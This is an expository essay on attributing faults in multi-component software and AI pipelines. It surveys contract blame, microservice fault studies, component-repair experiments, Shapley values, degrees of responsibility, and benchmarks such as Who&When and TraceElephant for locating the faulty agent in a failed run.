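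A later experiment used weaker contracts, closer to what programmers write. Some languages let programmers declare data types, such as "a list of text strings", in some modules and omit them in others. The computer can then check the declared types wherever the two kinds of module meet. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2021) simulated a "rational programmer" who reads the error message, adds types to the module it points to and runs the program again. The search succeeds when the language's type checker rejects the new types, because that exposes the mismatch.

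Across 72,192 scenarios, the researchers compared error messages that assigned blame with messages from the same checks that did not. In about 10% of the scenarios, the simulated programmer found the mistake with blame but not without it. In most of the others, blame made no difference, and it rarely shortened a search that would have succeeded anyway. This is a modest benefit for a feature that can slow a program down considerably. But they kept only mistakes that crashed the program even with all type checks removed, to compare every method on the same cases. That probably understates the value of checking interfaces, since checks should help most with mistakes that would otherwise produce a wrong answer without a crash.

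Blame mattered much more when the mistake was in the interface itself. In *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2*, Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2023) studied libraries that worked correctly but had wrong type declarations, which other programmers had relied on. They ran 29,400 scenarios. With full checks and blame, the simulated programmer located the mismatch in nearly 90% of them. It succeeded in just under 65% with no type checks, relying only on the eventual crash, and in only about 45% with full checks but no blame.

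Checking without blame did worse than not checking because the program stopped just as the value crossed the interface. The error message at that point usually listed only modules on the customer's side, none of which contained the mistake. An AI pipeline could easily have the same problem. If a validator rejects a badly formed answer but doesn't record which component produced it, the insurer learns that something is wrong and may start looking on the wrong side of the interface.

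### What happened when companies split programs into services

A microservice system divides one application into many small programs that run separately and communicate over a network. Companies adopt this design mainly so that teams can develop and replace each service independently. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2018) report in *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* that the Chinese messaging app WeChat had more than 3,000 services by 2018. They interviewed 16 engineers from 12 companies, who described 22 faults they had dealt with. The table groups these faults by where the cause lay and gives average times calculated from the hours the engineers reported for each fault.

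| Where the cause lay | Number of faults | Example | Average time to find and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one service | 7 | A price appeared in the wrong format for French | 8 hours |
| In the interaction between services | 10 | Messages appeared in the wrong order | 37 hours |
| In the configuration | 5 | Two memory limits conflicted | 40 hours |

The engineers said that faults inside one service also occur in ordinary single programs, but that interaction faults and configuration faults affecting a whole cluster of machines are particular to microservices. Splitting a program into services had therefore created new kinds of fault, and interaction faults took more than four times as long to resolve as internal ones.

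This is weaker evidence against decomposition than it appears. The engineers chose which faults to describe, and people tend to remember the difficult ones. They also estimated the hours afterwards, though Zhou and colleagues asked them to check with co-workers and bug-tracking records. More importantly, nobody timed the search for comparable faults in a single program of the same size. Such a program would have had no messages between services that could get out of order, but its engineers might have spent longer on its other bugs.

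The fault that took longest, at 80 hours, involved two conflicting memory limits, one in the software that ran a service and one in the container around it. The conflict sometimes led the container system to shut the service down. Changing either limit could have solved the problem. Each limit was wrong only in combination with the other, so an investigator who checked them separately would have found nothing to correct.

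To measure the benefit of better records, Zhou and colleagues reproduced all 22 faults in TrainTicket, a railway booking system they had built from 41 services. Six graduate students who knew the system searched for the faults with different tools. Some had plain logs, some had searchable logs with charts, and some also had traces, which link all the records belonging to one customer's request. The ten interaction faults took an average of 5.8 hours with plain logs, 4.2 with searchable logs and 3.0 with traces. Traces made little difference for faults inside one service, which the students usually found quickly anyway. Nobody found two of the configuration faults, including the conflicting memory limits, with any of the tools.

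One of the interaction faults shows why traces helped. A VIP passenger who cancelled a ticket received too small a refund because the system did not pass the passenger's login token to some services that needed it. Students with logs noticed that the refund rate for food looked low and suspected the food service. The trace listed every service involved in the cancellation, including one that supplied a general refund rate. That rate was even lower, which brought the student with the trace closer to the cause.

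The students did better still when they could compare a failed run with a successful one, and their average time on nine of the interaction faults fell from 3.2 hours to 2.1. But sometimes the two traces looked the same. In one case, bookings could fail while an administrator was examining tickets for the same station, and the failed run contained the same calls between the same services as the successful one. The difference appeared only after the student added information about the ticket service's internal state, which required a good guess about what to add. The largest trace in this part of the study had about 2,700 events, whereas traces in large industrial systems have tens of thousands to millions.

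Researchers still use TrainTicket, although it contains faults beyond those planted in it. *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices* describes 1,575 tests that uncovered 51 faults in the system, some of which did not fit existing classifications. A researcher who plants one fault in TrainTicket therefore can't assume that it is the only one. *TrainTicketTrace* (2026) partly addresses this problem by providing recorded runs of a reference version for comparison with runs of nine versions containing planted faults.

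Language models can do some of this reading. OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tested them on 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with about 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 11% of the cases using an agent designed for the task. That model is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The task is also narrower than fault attribution, because a model only has to name the recorded cause, not show that correcting it alone would have prevented the failure.

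### Why contracts would have missed many of these faults

Four of the ten interaction faults in the survey by Zhou and colleagues came from messages, requests or updates happening in an unexpected order. Each message could have satisfied a contract on its contents, so catching the fault would have required a contract that also specified the order. The engineers had apparently not realised that the order mattered.

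Another fault closely resembles the game in the blame-shifting experiment. One service handled two kinds of request with a shared pool of workers, and when too many requests of one kind arrived, requests of the other kind timed out. In the TrainTicket version, people searching for tickets use up the capacity that people booking tickets need. If a contract required the service to answer every booking promptly, the service would be blamed even if the component that sent it too many searches was at fault, because each search would be valid.

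Contracts would have worked better on some of the other faults. A precondition that required a login token with every refund request would have failed as soon as a service left the token out, and the system would have identified that service as the source of the fault. An interface check can detect this fault because it spread through missing data. Contracts are much less useful for problems with the timing or frequency of events, or with machine configuration, unless the engineers foresaw the problem and wrote a rule about it.

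AI pipelines can fail in all of these ways. Two agents may edit the same document at once, or one may use up a shared allowance of model calls and leave another with none. AI pipelines have the additional problem that much of what passes between their components is ordinary prose.

### What a contract for a language model's output could require

Findler and Felleisen describe a contract for a square root function. The contract squares the answer and checks that the result is within 0.01 of the original number. It doesn't matter how the function works, because checking a square root is much easier than finding one. Some tasks for language models are similar. A computer can run tests on a program that a model writes, or at least check that a date the model extracts from a form appears there.

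A summary has no equivalent check. The insurer could require its drafting model to produce "a faithful summary of the policy", but to judge whether the model had done so, someone would have to read the policy and decide which exclusions mattered for this claim. That is most of the work the insurer bought the model to do. What a computer can check is narrower:

- the letter gives the policy number that the document reader extracted
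- every sentence it quotes appears word for word in the policy
- any payment it promises is within the policy's limit

A letter could pass all three checks and still mislead the customer by leaving out an exclusion.

The insurer could ask a second language model to judge faithfulness, but the contract would then contain a component that makes mistakes. If the judge rejected a letter, the insurer would not know whether the drafting model or the judge was wrong, and a person might have to read the policy after all. Dimoulas and colleagues' third party is useful here because it at least reminds the investigator that the check may be at fault. Their formal guarantee would not help much, though, because it covers contracts that misuse the values they receive, and a judge can follow its instructions and still misread the letter.

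Blame shifting also depends on the failure recurring when the program is rerun, which is not certain with a language model. The insurer could avoid rerunning it by applying stricter contracts to the outputs already in the trace. If it suspected the retriever, for example, it could check the dates on the policy that the retriever supplied during the failed run. This would show whether that output was wrong, but not whether a correct one would have led to a better letter.

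Even with these difficulties, a contract can be useful without covering everything. In the burst pipe case, a rule that the date of the damage must fall within the policy dates would have been enough. The insurer's pipeline had such a rule in its checker at the end, where it could hold the letter but could not identify which component had caused the mismatch. The same rule at the retriever's interface would have stopped the run before the drafting model wrote anything and identified the retriever as the source. Similar rules for the document reader would let an investigator eliminate some explanations and spend more time on the drafting model, whose work is harder to check.

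The 2023 experiment by Lazarek and colleagues partly supports this reply. Type declarations specify very little about what a program should do, yet with blame they led the simulated programmer to the mistake nearly 90% of the time. But the researchers had planted the mistakes in the types, so the figure applies to the sort of mistake that types can reveal. Language models often make a different sort, giving a correctly formatted answer with the wrong content. How much partial contracts would help an AI pipeline depends on how many of its failures break a rule that someone can write down, and that will vary a great deal between a pipeline that extracts dates and one that gives advice.

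Partial contracts can also distort blame. In the prime-number program, `primes` was blamed first because its contract was the most precise, while the contract for `sift` required only that it return a list. Similarly, a supplier that guarantees accurate text breaches its contract whenever it passes on someone else's error, while one that guarantees only "some text" almost never does. If the blamed supplier has to pay, suppliers have a reason to promise as little as possible. The insurer could demand equally strict contracts from all four suppliers, or agree with them that the first component to fail a check is only the starting point for the search.

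## An image-captioning pipeline repaired one component at a time

A photo caption has no specification that a computer could check in full, so in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge a pipeline's captions and to correct the output of its components one at a time. This was an early attempt to measure how much each component of a machine-learning pipeline contributes to its failures. The models are long superseded, and a single model can now caption a photograph, but newer pipelines still face the two obstacles the researchers found.

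### How people stood in for better components

The pipeline had three separately trained components. A visual detector chose words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it found in the photograph and gave each word a score. A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and chose the best match.

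The researchers paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to correct the detector's word lists, and then ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected lists. This let them test whether a better detector would help without building one, which would have taken a lot of engineering. For the language model, workers marked captions that read badly or described an implausible scene, and the researchers removed these before the reranking step. For the reranker, workers looked at the photograph and its ten highest-ranked captions and chose up to three that fitted best.

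Workers also rated the final captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it an overall score of 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment covered 1,000 photographs, and repairing all three components and rating the results cost up to $1,850.

| Components repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
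| All three | 86.9% |

The pipeline's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, but the order in the table partly reflects how thorough each simulated repair was. For the reranker, workers could choose the best of ten captions, and no later component could spoil their choice. For the language model, they could only delete captions and couldn't add good ones that the model had failed to write.

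The results also show that a component can often be wrong without causing a failure. Workers preferred a different caption from the reranker's for 77% of the photographs, but repairing the reranker raised the share of satisfactory captions by only 16 percentage points. Sometimes the reranker's original choice was already satisfactory. For 19% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, so the reranker could not have chosen a better one that would have satisfied them.

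### Entangled components and harmful repairs

One obstacle was that the quality of a component's work depended on its input, which Nushi and colleagues call entanglement. In one example, the caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Each component had made the mistake a little worse, and the researchers concluded that they could not separate the three contributions.

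The other obstacle was that a correct repair could make the final caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After the researchers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference of seven photographs could be chance, but scores from an automatic comparison with human-written captions also fell. The language model sometimes turned a correct activity into a nonsensical caption, such as "A woman holding an office".

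An investigator can't use the average gains to decide what went wrong with any one caption. The three separate repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, or 27.5 in total, and all three together gained 29.1. These totals could be close even if the components often affected one another, because two kinds of case can cancel out across a thousand photographs. A photograph with alternative repairs, where correcting either of two components is enough, adds to both separate gains but only once to the joint gain. A photograph that needs a joint repair adds only to the joint gain.

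Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had already described the underlying problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), summing it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model learns to use its inputs in combination, so when one input changes, the best use of all the others may change too. If a component's output has always been slightly off, the model that receives it has probably learned to compensate, and correcting the output will then cause new errors. When developers stack several such corrections, they can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse.

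This complicates fault attribution because a supplier can cause a failure by fixing a mistake. Suppose the insurer's document reader always swapped the day and the month, and the insurer had told its drafting model to swap them back. If the reader's supplier corrects the dates without telling anyone, the letters will contain wrong dates. Under the but-for test, the correction is a cause of the failure. But the reader now meets its specification, and the supplier would reasonably point out that the insurer built its pipeline around a known defect.

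### Do language-model pipelines have the same problems?

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divided maths problems among several calls to the same model, each of which received only the previous call's output. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of one set of problems in a single call but only 15% as a four-stage pipeline. When every stage also received the original problem, the pipeline solved 55.5%.

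The researchers then built a pipeline that lost most of its information at one known interface, and showed the original problem to one stage at a time. For all seven models tested, showing it to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before. On one set of problems, showing it to the earlier stage was 0.5 to 7 points worse than doing nothing for all seven models, and on another set it was worse for three. The models had at most 24 billion parameters, so today's leading models may lose less.

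In a related pipeline, the first stage had to list the numbers in the problem. Giving the later stages access to the original problem raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 36.5 points, but by only 7 points once the researchers told the first stage to also keep the relationships between the numbers. The pipeline's owner could therefore recover most of the lost accuracy by changing either what the first stage writes or what the later stages can read. Without a specification for the interface, it isn't obvious whether to blame the first stage's output or the later stages' limited input.

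Better components can also work worse together. In a test in *RAGExplorer* (2026), a question-answering pipeline answered 55% of questions correctly with a large retriever and a large reranker, and 59% with smaller versions of both. The large retriever had found more text similar to the right passage but irrelevant, which confused the reranker. *Beyond Localization* (2026) reports a similar effect in three systems that repair software bugs. Giving the systems each bug's exact location raised their overall success rates to between 39% and 43%, but they failed on some bugs they had previously fixed.

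Some developers now design around these effects. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component its own score, trained to predict whether that component's output will help the final result. Changing one component can make the scores for the others inaccurate, so the method updates the scores as the pipeline changes and keeps a change only if the whole pipeline improves on test cases. Anyone using these scores to assign fault would need the versions in use when the failure happened.

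The analysis in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes that using a better model for one component never harms the others. This assumption makes it much easier to search for a good combination of models, but the results above show that it isn't generally true.

Repairing one component at a time still works well when one component is clearly the bottleneck. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) describes a modern version of the captioning experiment, in which researchers gave a retail question-answering system the correct output for one stage at a time. When given the correct evidence, the system answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly, so its main difficulty was finding that evidence. The researchers didn't need crowd workers because they already knew the correct output of each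 stage.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

When the benefit of one repair depends on another, an investigator may prefer to divide the credit between components. In an invented example, a pipeline has a detector and a ranker, and 50% of its captions are acceptable with no repair. Repairing only the detector raises this to 55%, repairing only the ranker raises it to 52%, and repairing both raises it to 75%.

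Repairing the detector first adds 5 points. Repairing it after the ranker adds 23, taking the total from 52% to 75%. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average gain from repairing a component over all possible repair orders, so the detector's value is 14 points. Repairing the ranker adds 2 points if it is done first and 20 if it is done second, so the ranker's value is 11. Together the two values account for the whole gain of 25 points.

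This is the only method that meets four conditions, which *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists in using it to credit AI agents:

- the shares add up to the total gain
- components that contribute equally get equal shares
- a component that never makes a difference gets nothing
- when two measures of success are added together, so are the shares

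Calculating Shapley values requires a result for every combination of repairs. Three components have eight combinations, but Nushi and colleagues published results for only five, leaving out the pairs, so their table isn't enough to calculate the values. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested all sixteen combinations for AI agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every module and replaced it with a stronger one in some or all of them.

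The models Yang and colleagues used are now old, but their results show the same problems as the captioning pipeline. In algebra, the original agent solved 21.6% of problems. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning alone reduced this to 18.4%, although they describe the change as an improvement. Using it for both planning and action raised the score to 63.2%. Some Shapley values were negative. On a ticket-booking task, using the larger Llama 3 70B as the action module lowered the score by an average of 27.5 points.

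A Shapley value also depends on what the investigator counts as a repair. Yang and colleagues repeated one test with a different starting model and checked whether pairs of replacement models kept the same order. For reasoning, 92% of pairs did, but for reflection only 58%, when chance would give about 50%. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports the same difficulty with the simpler method of replacing one agent's model at a time. The ranking of agents changed with the substitute model. Two suppliers could therefore get different shares of the fault from the same pipeline by proposing different standards for a competent component.

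When an investigator applies the value to a single failure, equal shares also don't show whether one repair would be enough or two are needed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the value to assign half the responsibility to each of two steps that caused a failure only in combination, so correcting either would have been enough. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses it to assign the same shares to two faults that were each sufficient to cause the failure, so both needed correcting.

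In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid this by re-running the agents to find the smallest sets of corrections that prevent the failure. In their small controlled tests, a method that always picked the two components with the highest Shapley values found every joint repair but never identified alternative repairs correctly.

### Degrees of responsibility

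Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern developed a measure that does separate these cases. It rests on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which extends the but-for test. An event counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it if some other facts were changed. Extra conditions limit those changes. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suzy's throw fails the ordinary but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Under the extended definition, it is a cause because the outcome would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle.

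Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter could change the result by switching, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, any one of the winner's voters could change the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

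With two alternative repairs, correcting either component alone prevents the failure, so each has a degree of 1. With a joint repair of two components, each correction makes a difference only once the other has been made, so each has a degree of 1/2. The table compares the two measures, using the insurer's letter for the last case. In that case, the document reader misread the date, and the insurer had to correct both the reader and either the retriever or the checker.

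| Failure | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two alternative repairs | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Joint repair of two components | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Insurer's letter with the misread date | Reader 2/3, retriever 1/6, checker 1/6 | 1/2 each |

For the insurer's letter, the Shapley value gives the reader component the largest share because every successful repair includes it. The degree of responsibility is the same for all three components, since each correction needs exactly one other. But degrees of responsibility are not shares and don't have to add up to 1. An insurer dividing a bill would have to rescale them, and two components would then get half each whether they had both scored 1 or both scored 1/2.

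Both measures assume that the investigator knows what would have happened under each combination of corrections. Chockler and Halpern assume a complete model of how each variable depends on the others. With language models, the investigator would have to estimate probabilities from repeated runs. The definition of causation also gives different answers for different models of the same event. If the model leaves out which rock hit the bottle first, Billy's throw also counts as a cause.

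### Who ought to have acted differently

A high score on either measure does not mean anybody behaved badly. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They measure blame separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible beforehand. In a firing squad of ten, where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

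Even this measure of blame covers only what a person believed, or should have believed, about the consequences. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to assessing conduct by considering whether an agent had another strategy that could have prevented the outcome. In one of its examples, an agent with an 80% chance of stopping the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 40% chance. But the ability to prevent harm does not always create a duty to do so. For instance, the drafting model might have detected that the insurer's policy was out of date, but nobody had assigned it that task.

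In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, because normality affects which events people call causes. The investigator must then decide what is normal for each component, and suppliers may dispute that decision as fiercely as the fault itself.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, distinguish causing harm from being culpable for it. Their system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots calculates degrees of responsibility, but it also reports which duties each party had and whether the party broke them. They show why this matters with an attack in which one agent does harm only if it has received an ordinary message from another. The sender is a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1, but under their approach it is not culpable because it broke no duty. The approach depends on somebody having recorded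 the duties before the failure.

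## Naming the faulty agent from the log

Measuring responsibility by correcting components requires rerunning the pipeline, sometimes once for every combination of corrections. Most developers start with the easier method of reading the failed run's trace and deciding which component went wrong. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether a language model can do this for them. They have mostly used traces from teams of AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as a web browser.

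### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this problem. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The program CaptainAgent generated 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and each contributed one failure. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The tasks had known answers, so it was clear which runs had failed.

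Every failure has a label that names one agent and one step as the source of the "decisive error". Zhang and colleagues call an agent's action at a given step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, then letting the run continue, would turn the failure into a success. This is the but-for test applied to single steps. If several steps pass the test, the label names the earliest.

Three experts chose the labels by reading the traces, which took each of them about 23 to 31 hours. Each label is an expert's estimate of what would have happened if an action had been different, because the experts did not test this by replacing actions and continuing the runs. They were unsure about a sizeable minority of cases and settled those by discussion, after some initial disagreement.

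Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors, using three methods:

- all at once, where the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step
- step by step, where the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive
- binary search, where the model chooses the half of the trace that contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains

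Having the model read the whole trace at once worked best for naming the faulty agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Having it read step by step worked best for naming the faulty step, but accuracy was only 14.2%. Both figures are averages over the generated and hand-built systems, and over tests where the model was or wasn't given the correct answer to the task. Longer traces were much harder, with the best step accuracy falling from 25.5% for the generated teams, whose traces average about 9 steps, to 8.8% for Magentic-One, whose traces average about 29.

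### Results with newer models

Current models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the benchmark.

| Model | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
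| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These scores come from only part of the benchmark, apparently 63 failures of generated teams and 28 of the hand-built team. The best step score for the hand-built team, 39.3%, is 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. Opus 4.8 got only one more answer right than Opus 5. The improvement from 8.8% to over 35% is still too large to put down to chance, but the labels have been public since 2025, so some of these models may have seen them in training.

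Opus 5 named the right agent in the hand-built team more than twice as often as it named the right step. An owner who knows only which agent failed can decide which supplier to contact, but may have little to tell them. If a web-browsing agent acted a dozen times during the run, somebody still has to find the bad search or the misread page.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the internal activity of seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, contains information about the error that is missing from their answers. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity, to estimate after each step of the trace whether the step was the decisive one. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the best prompting method found the decisive step in 14% of the generated teams' failures, while the probe found it in 48%.

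Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information than their answers express. But the probes were trained on labelled examples and the prompted models were not, so the probes could also have learned the annotators' habits, such as where in a trace they tend to place the error. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet does not have.

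A more practical option is to train a model specifically for this task. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both much larger general models, by up to 18% on Who&When. Those two models are older than the ones in the table.

### Recording inputs as well as outputs

The traces in Who&When show what each agent produced but not what it received. If the insurer's trace had the same gap, it would show that the retriever supplied last year's policy, but not whether the retriever had ignored the date of the damage or received the wrong date. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers working from the outputs alone could not reliably find the fault in at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

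Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with much fuller records. For each step, the trace includes everything the agent received, including its instructions and the earlier messages it could see. It also comes with a description of the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the code that connects them. They then removed parts of the record to measure how much each part helped. The table gives the results for the best of their methods that only read the trace, a GPT-4o agent that could look up any step.

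| What the record contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66% | 30% |

Inputs alone raised step accuracy by 6 points and the system description alone by 2, but together they raised it by 13. The description probably helps because it is the closest thing these systems have to a specification. An investigator who can see that an agent received a doubtful fact and passed it on still needs to know whether that agent was supposed to check facts.

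The agent scores are less impressive than they look, because an investigator who always named an agent that browses the web or edits code would be right fairly often without reading the trace. Such agents caused about half the failures in each of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied.

Errors made early in a run were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, GPT-4o identified the right step for 8% of the failures that began in the first third of the trace, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may not show until a later step fails, whereas late errors tend to leave visible contradictions. This makes hand-built systems harder to investigate, because errors in both of the ones they studied were concentrated in the early steps.

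### One agent compared with several

Two of the three systems in TraceElephant are the multi-agent ones from Who&When. The third, SWE-Agent, uses a single agent to fix software bugs and has modules for planning, orchestration and tool use. Chen and colleagues counted each module as a component, so they could measure attribution the same way for all three systems.

| System | Failures | Right component | Right step |
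|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainAgent (several agents) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (several agents) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (one agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons relevant to whether decomposition helps, and it shows almost no difference. If everything is on record, dividing the work among several agents seems to have little effect on how hard the fault is to find. The method mattered more. When GPT-4o read the traces one step at a time, it found the right step in 6.8% of SWE-Agent's failures and in 21% to 22% of the others.

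The comparison is not controlled, since SWE-Agent repaired code while the other two answered questions. It also leaves out monolithic models, which produce an answer in one pass and so have no intermediate steps to choose between. SWE-Agent has only one agent, but it has named modules and leaves a readable record every time it runs a command or edits a file. TraceElephant therefore tests whether making separate agents responsible for separate jobs helps an investigator, not how an investigator would fare with a monolithic model.

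### How the definition decides who is at fault

TraceElephant also defines the faulty agent differently from Who&When, so the two definitions can point to different agents. In the case of the insurer's letter about the burst pipe, either a correct policy from the retriever or a stricter check at the end would have prevented the failure. Under the Who&When rule, the earlier of the two errors is decisive, so the retriever is at fault.

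Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. They treat an error as recoverable as long as a later component has the job of catching it. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, they attribute the failure to the verifier. In the insurer's case, the error was still recoverable after the retriever supplied the wrong policy, because the checker had to compare the dates. Failure became inevitable when the checker approved the letter, so by this rule the checker is at fault.

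Each rule suits a different purpose. A developer who wants to stop bad information from entering the pipeline needs the earliest error, while one reviewing the safeguards needs the last missed chance to prevent the failure. The NTSB took the second approach to the Tempe crash when it named the operator. Under the Who&When rule, it would more likely have chosen the classifier's first wrong label.

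Either rule would be unfair to someone if a contract used it to decide who pays. A checker can only miss an error that another component has already made, so under the Who&When rule it would almost never be at fault for letting an error through. Under the TraceElephant rule, the checker's supplier would be at fault for nearly every error the checker was supposed to catch, however careless the other suppliers had been.

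The rules differ if the document reader misreads the date too. No single correction would then have prevented the letter, so no step meets the Who&When definition of a decisive error, even though the benchmark assumes that every failure has one. The TraceElephant rule would probably assign the fault to the document reader, because no later component had the job of comparing the date with the customer's form.

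### Experts who flag different steps

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question whether a failure has a single correct label. They hired three experts with between 5 and more than 10 years of experience in AI and gave them 289 traces from 121 systems. Each expert independently decided whether each step had helped to cause the failure, explained each error, and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours, with each expert spending roughly half an hour on each trace from a hand-built system.

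All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had flagged. Two agreed on another 27.8%, and only one expert flagged the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how to do the task. In one example, an expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepted starting with code, so the first would see an error in a step the second considered reasonable.

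According to In and colleagues, models have scored badly on Who&When partly because the benchmark marks a reasonable answer as wrong whenever the annotators chose another one. Their own benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them. A model analyses each trace three times, and its answers are also combined into a ranking. A model that ranks the steps in the same order as the experts scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on generated systems and 0.44 on hand-built ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guesses.

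The MP-Bench paper concludes that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came from the labels and not from any weakness in the models. Its evidence does not fully support this. MP-Bench is an easier test in some ways, because a model gets three attempts and earns credit for agreeing with any of the experts. Newer models also score much higher on Who&When, whose labels have not changed, so the older models must have missed errors that could be found.

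The low agreement may also partly reflect the instructions. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what should count as a correct strategy. The three annotators of TraceElephant worked from a strict definition and agreed more closely. Before discussing their answers, they scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A shared definition can make people more consistent, but consistency doesn't prove that they have found the cause. In and colleagues did not test whether correcting the flagged steps would have prevented the failures, so nobody knows how many of the steps flagged by one expert would pass the but-for test.

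A ranking may be more useful to a developer than a single answer, because the developer can start with the steps that everyone flagged and work down. In and colleagues got their best rankings by combining models from different companies. One combination of three scored 0.82 on generated systems, slightly above the best single model. A claim for compensation is harder to settle with a ranking. If only one of three experts had flagged the retriever's step, the retriever's supplier could point out that the other two had not.

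### Failures without a decisive step

Some failures have no moment when things went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied AI agents that deal with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. These agents mostly failed by stopping early or handing the customer to a human when they could still have completed the task.

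Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first action that made the customer's goal impossible to achieve, such as an irreversible change to a booking. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. For the other failures, they by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end of the trace.

The convention makes high scores easy to get. On three sets of failures in which the agents had mostly given up, always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than this on all three sets because it tended to choose an earlier step that looked like the root cause. Much of what looked like poor reading came from using a different definition of the decisive step. Telling another model, Mistral Small, that giving up counted as the decisive step raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on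 another.

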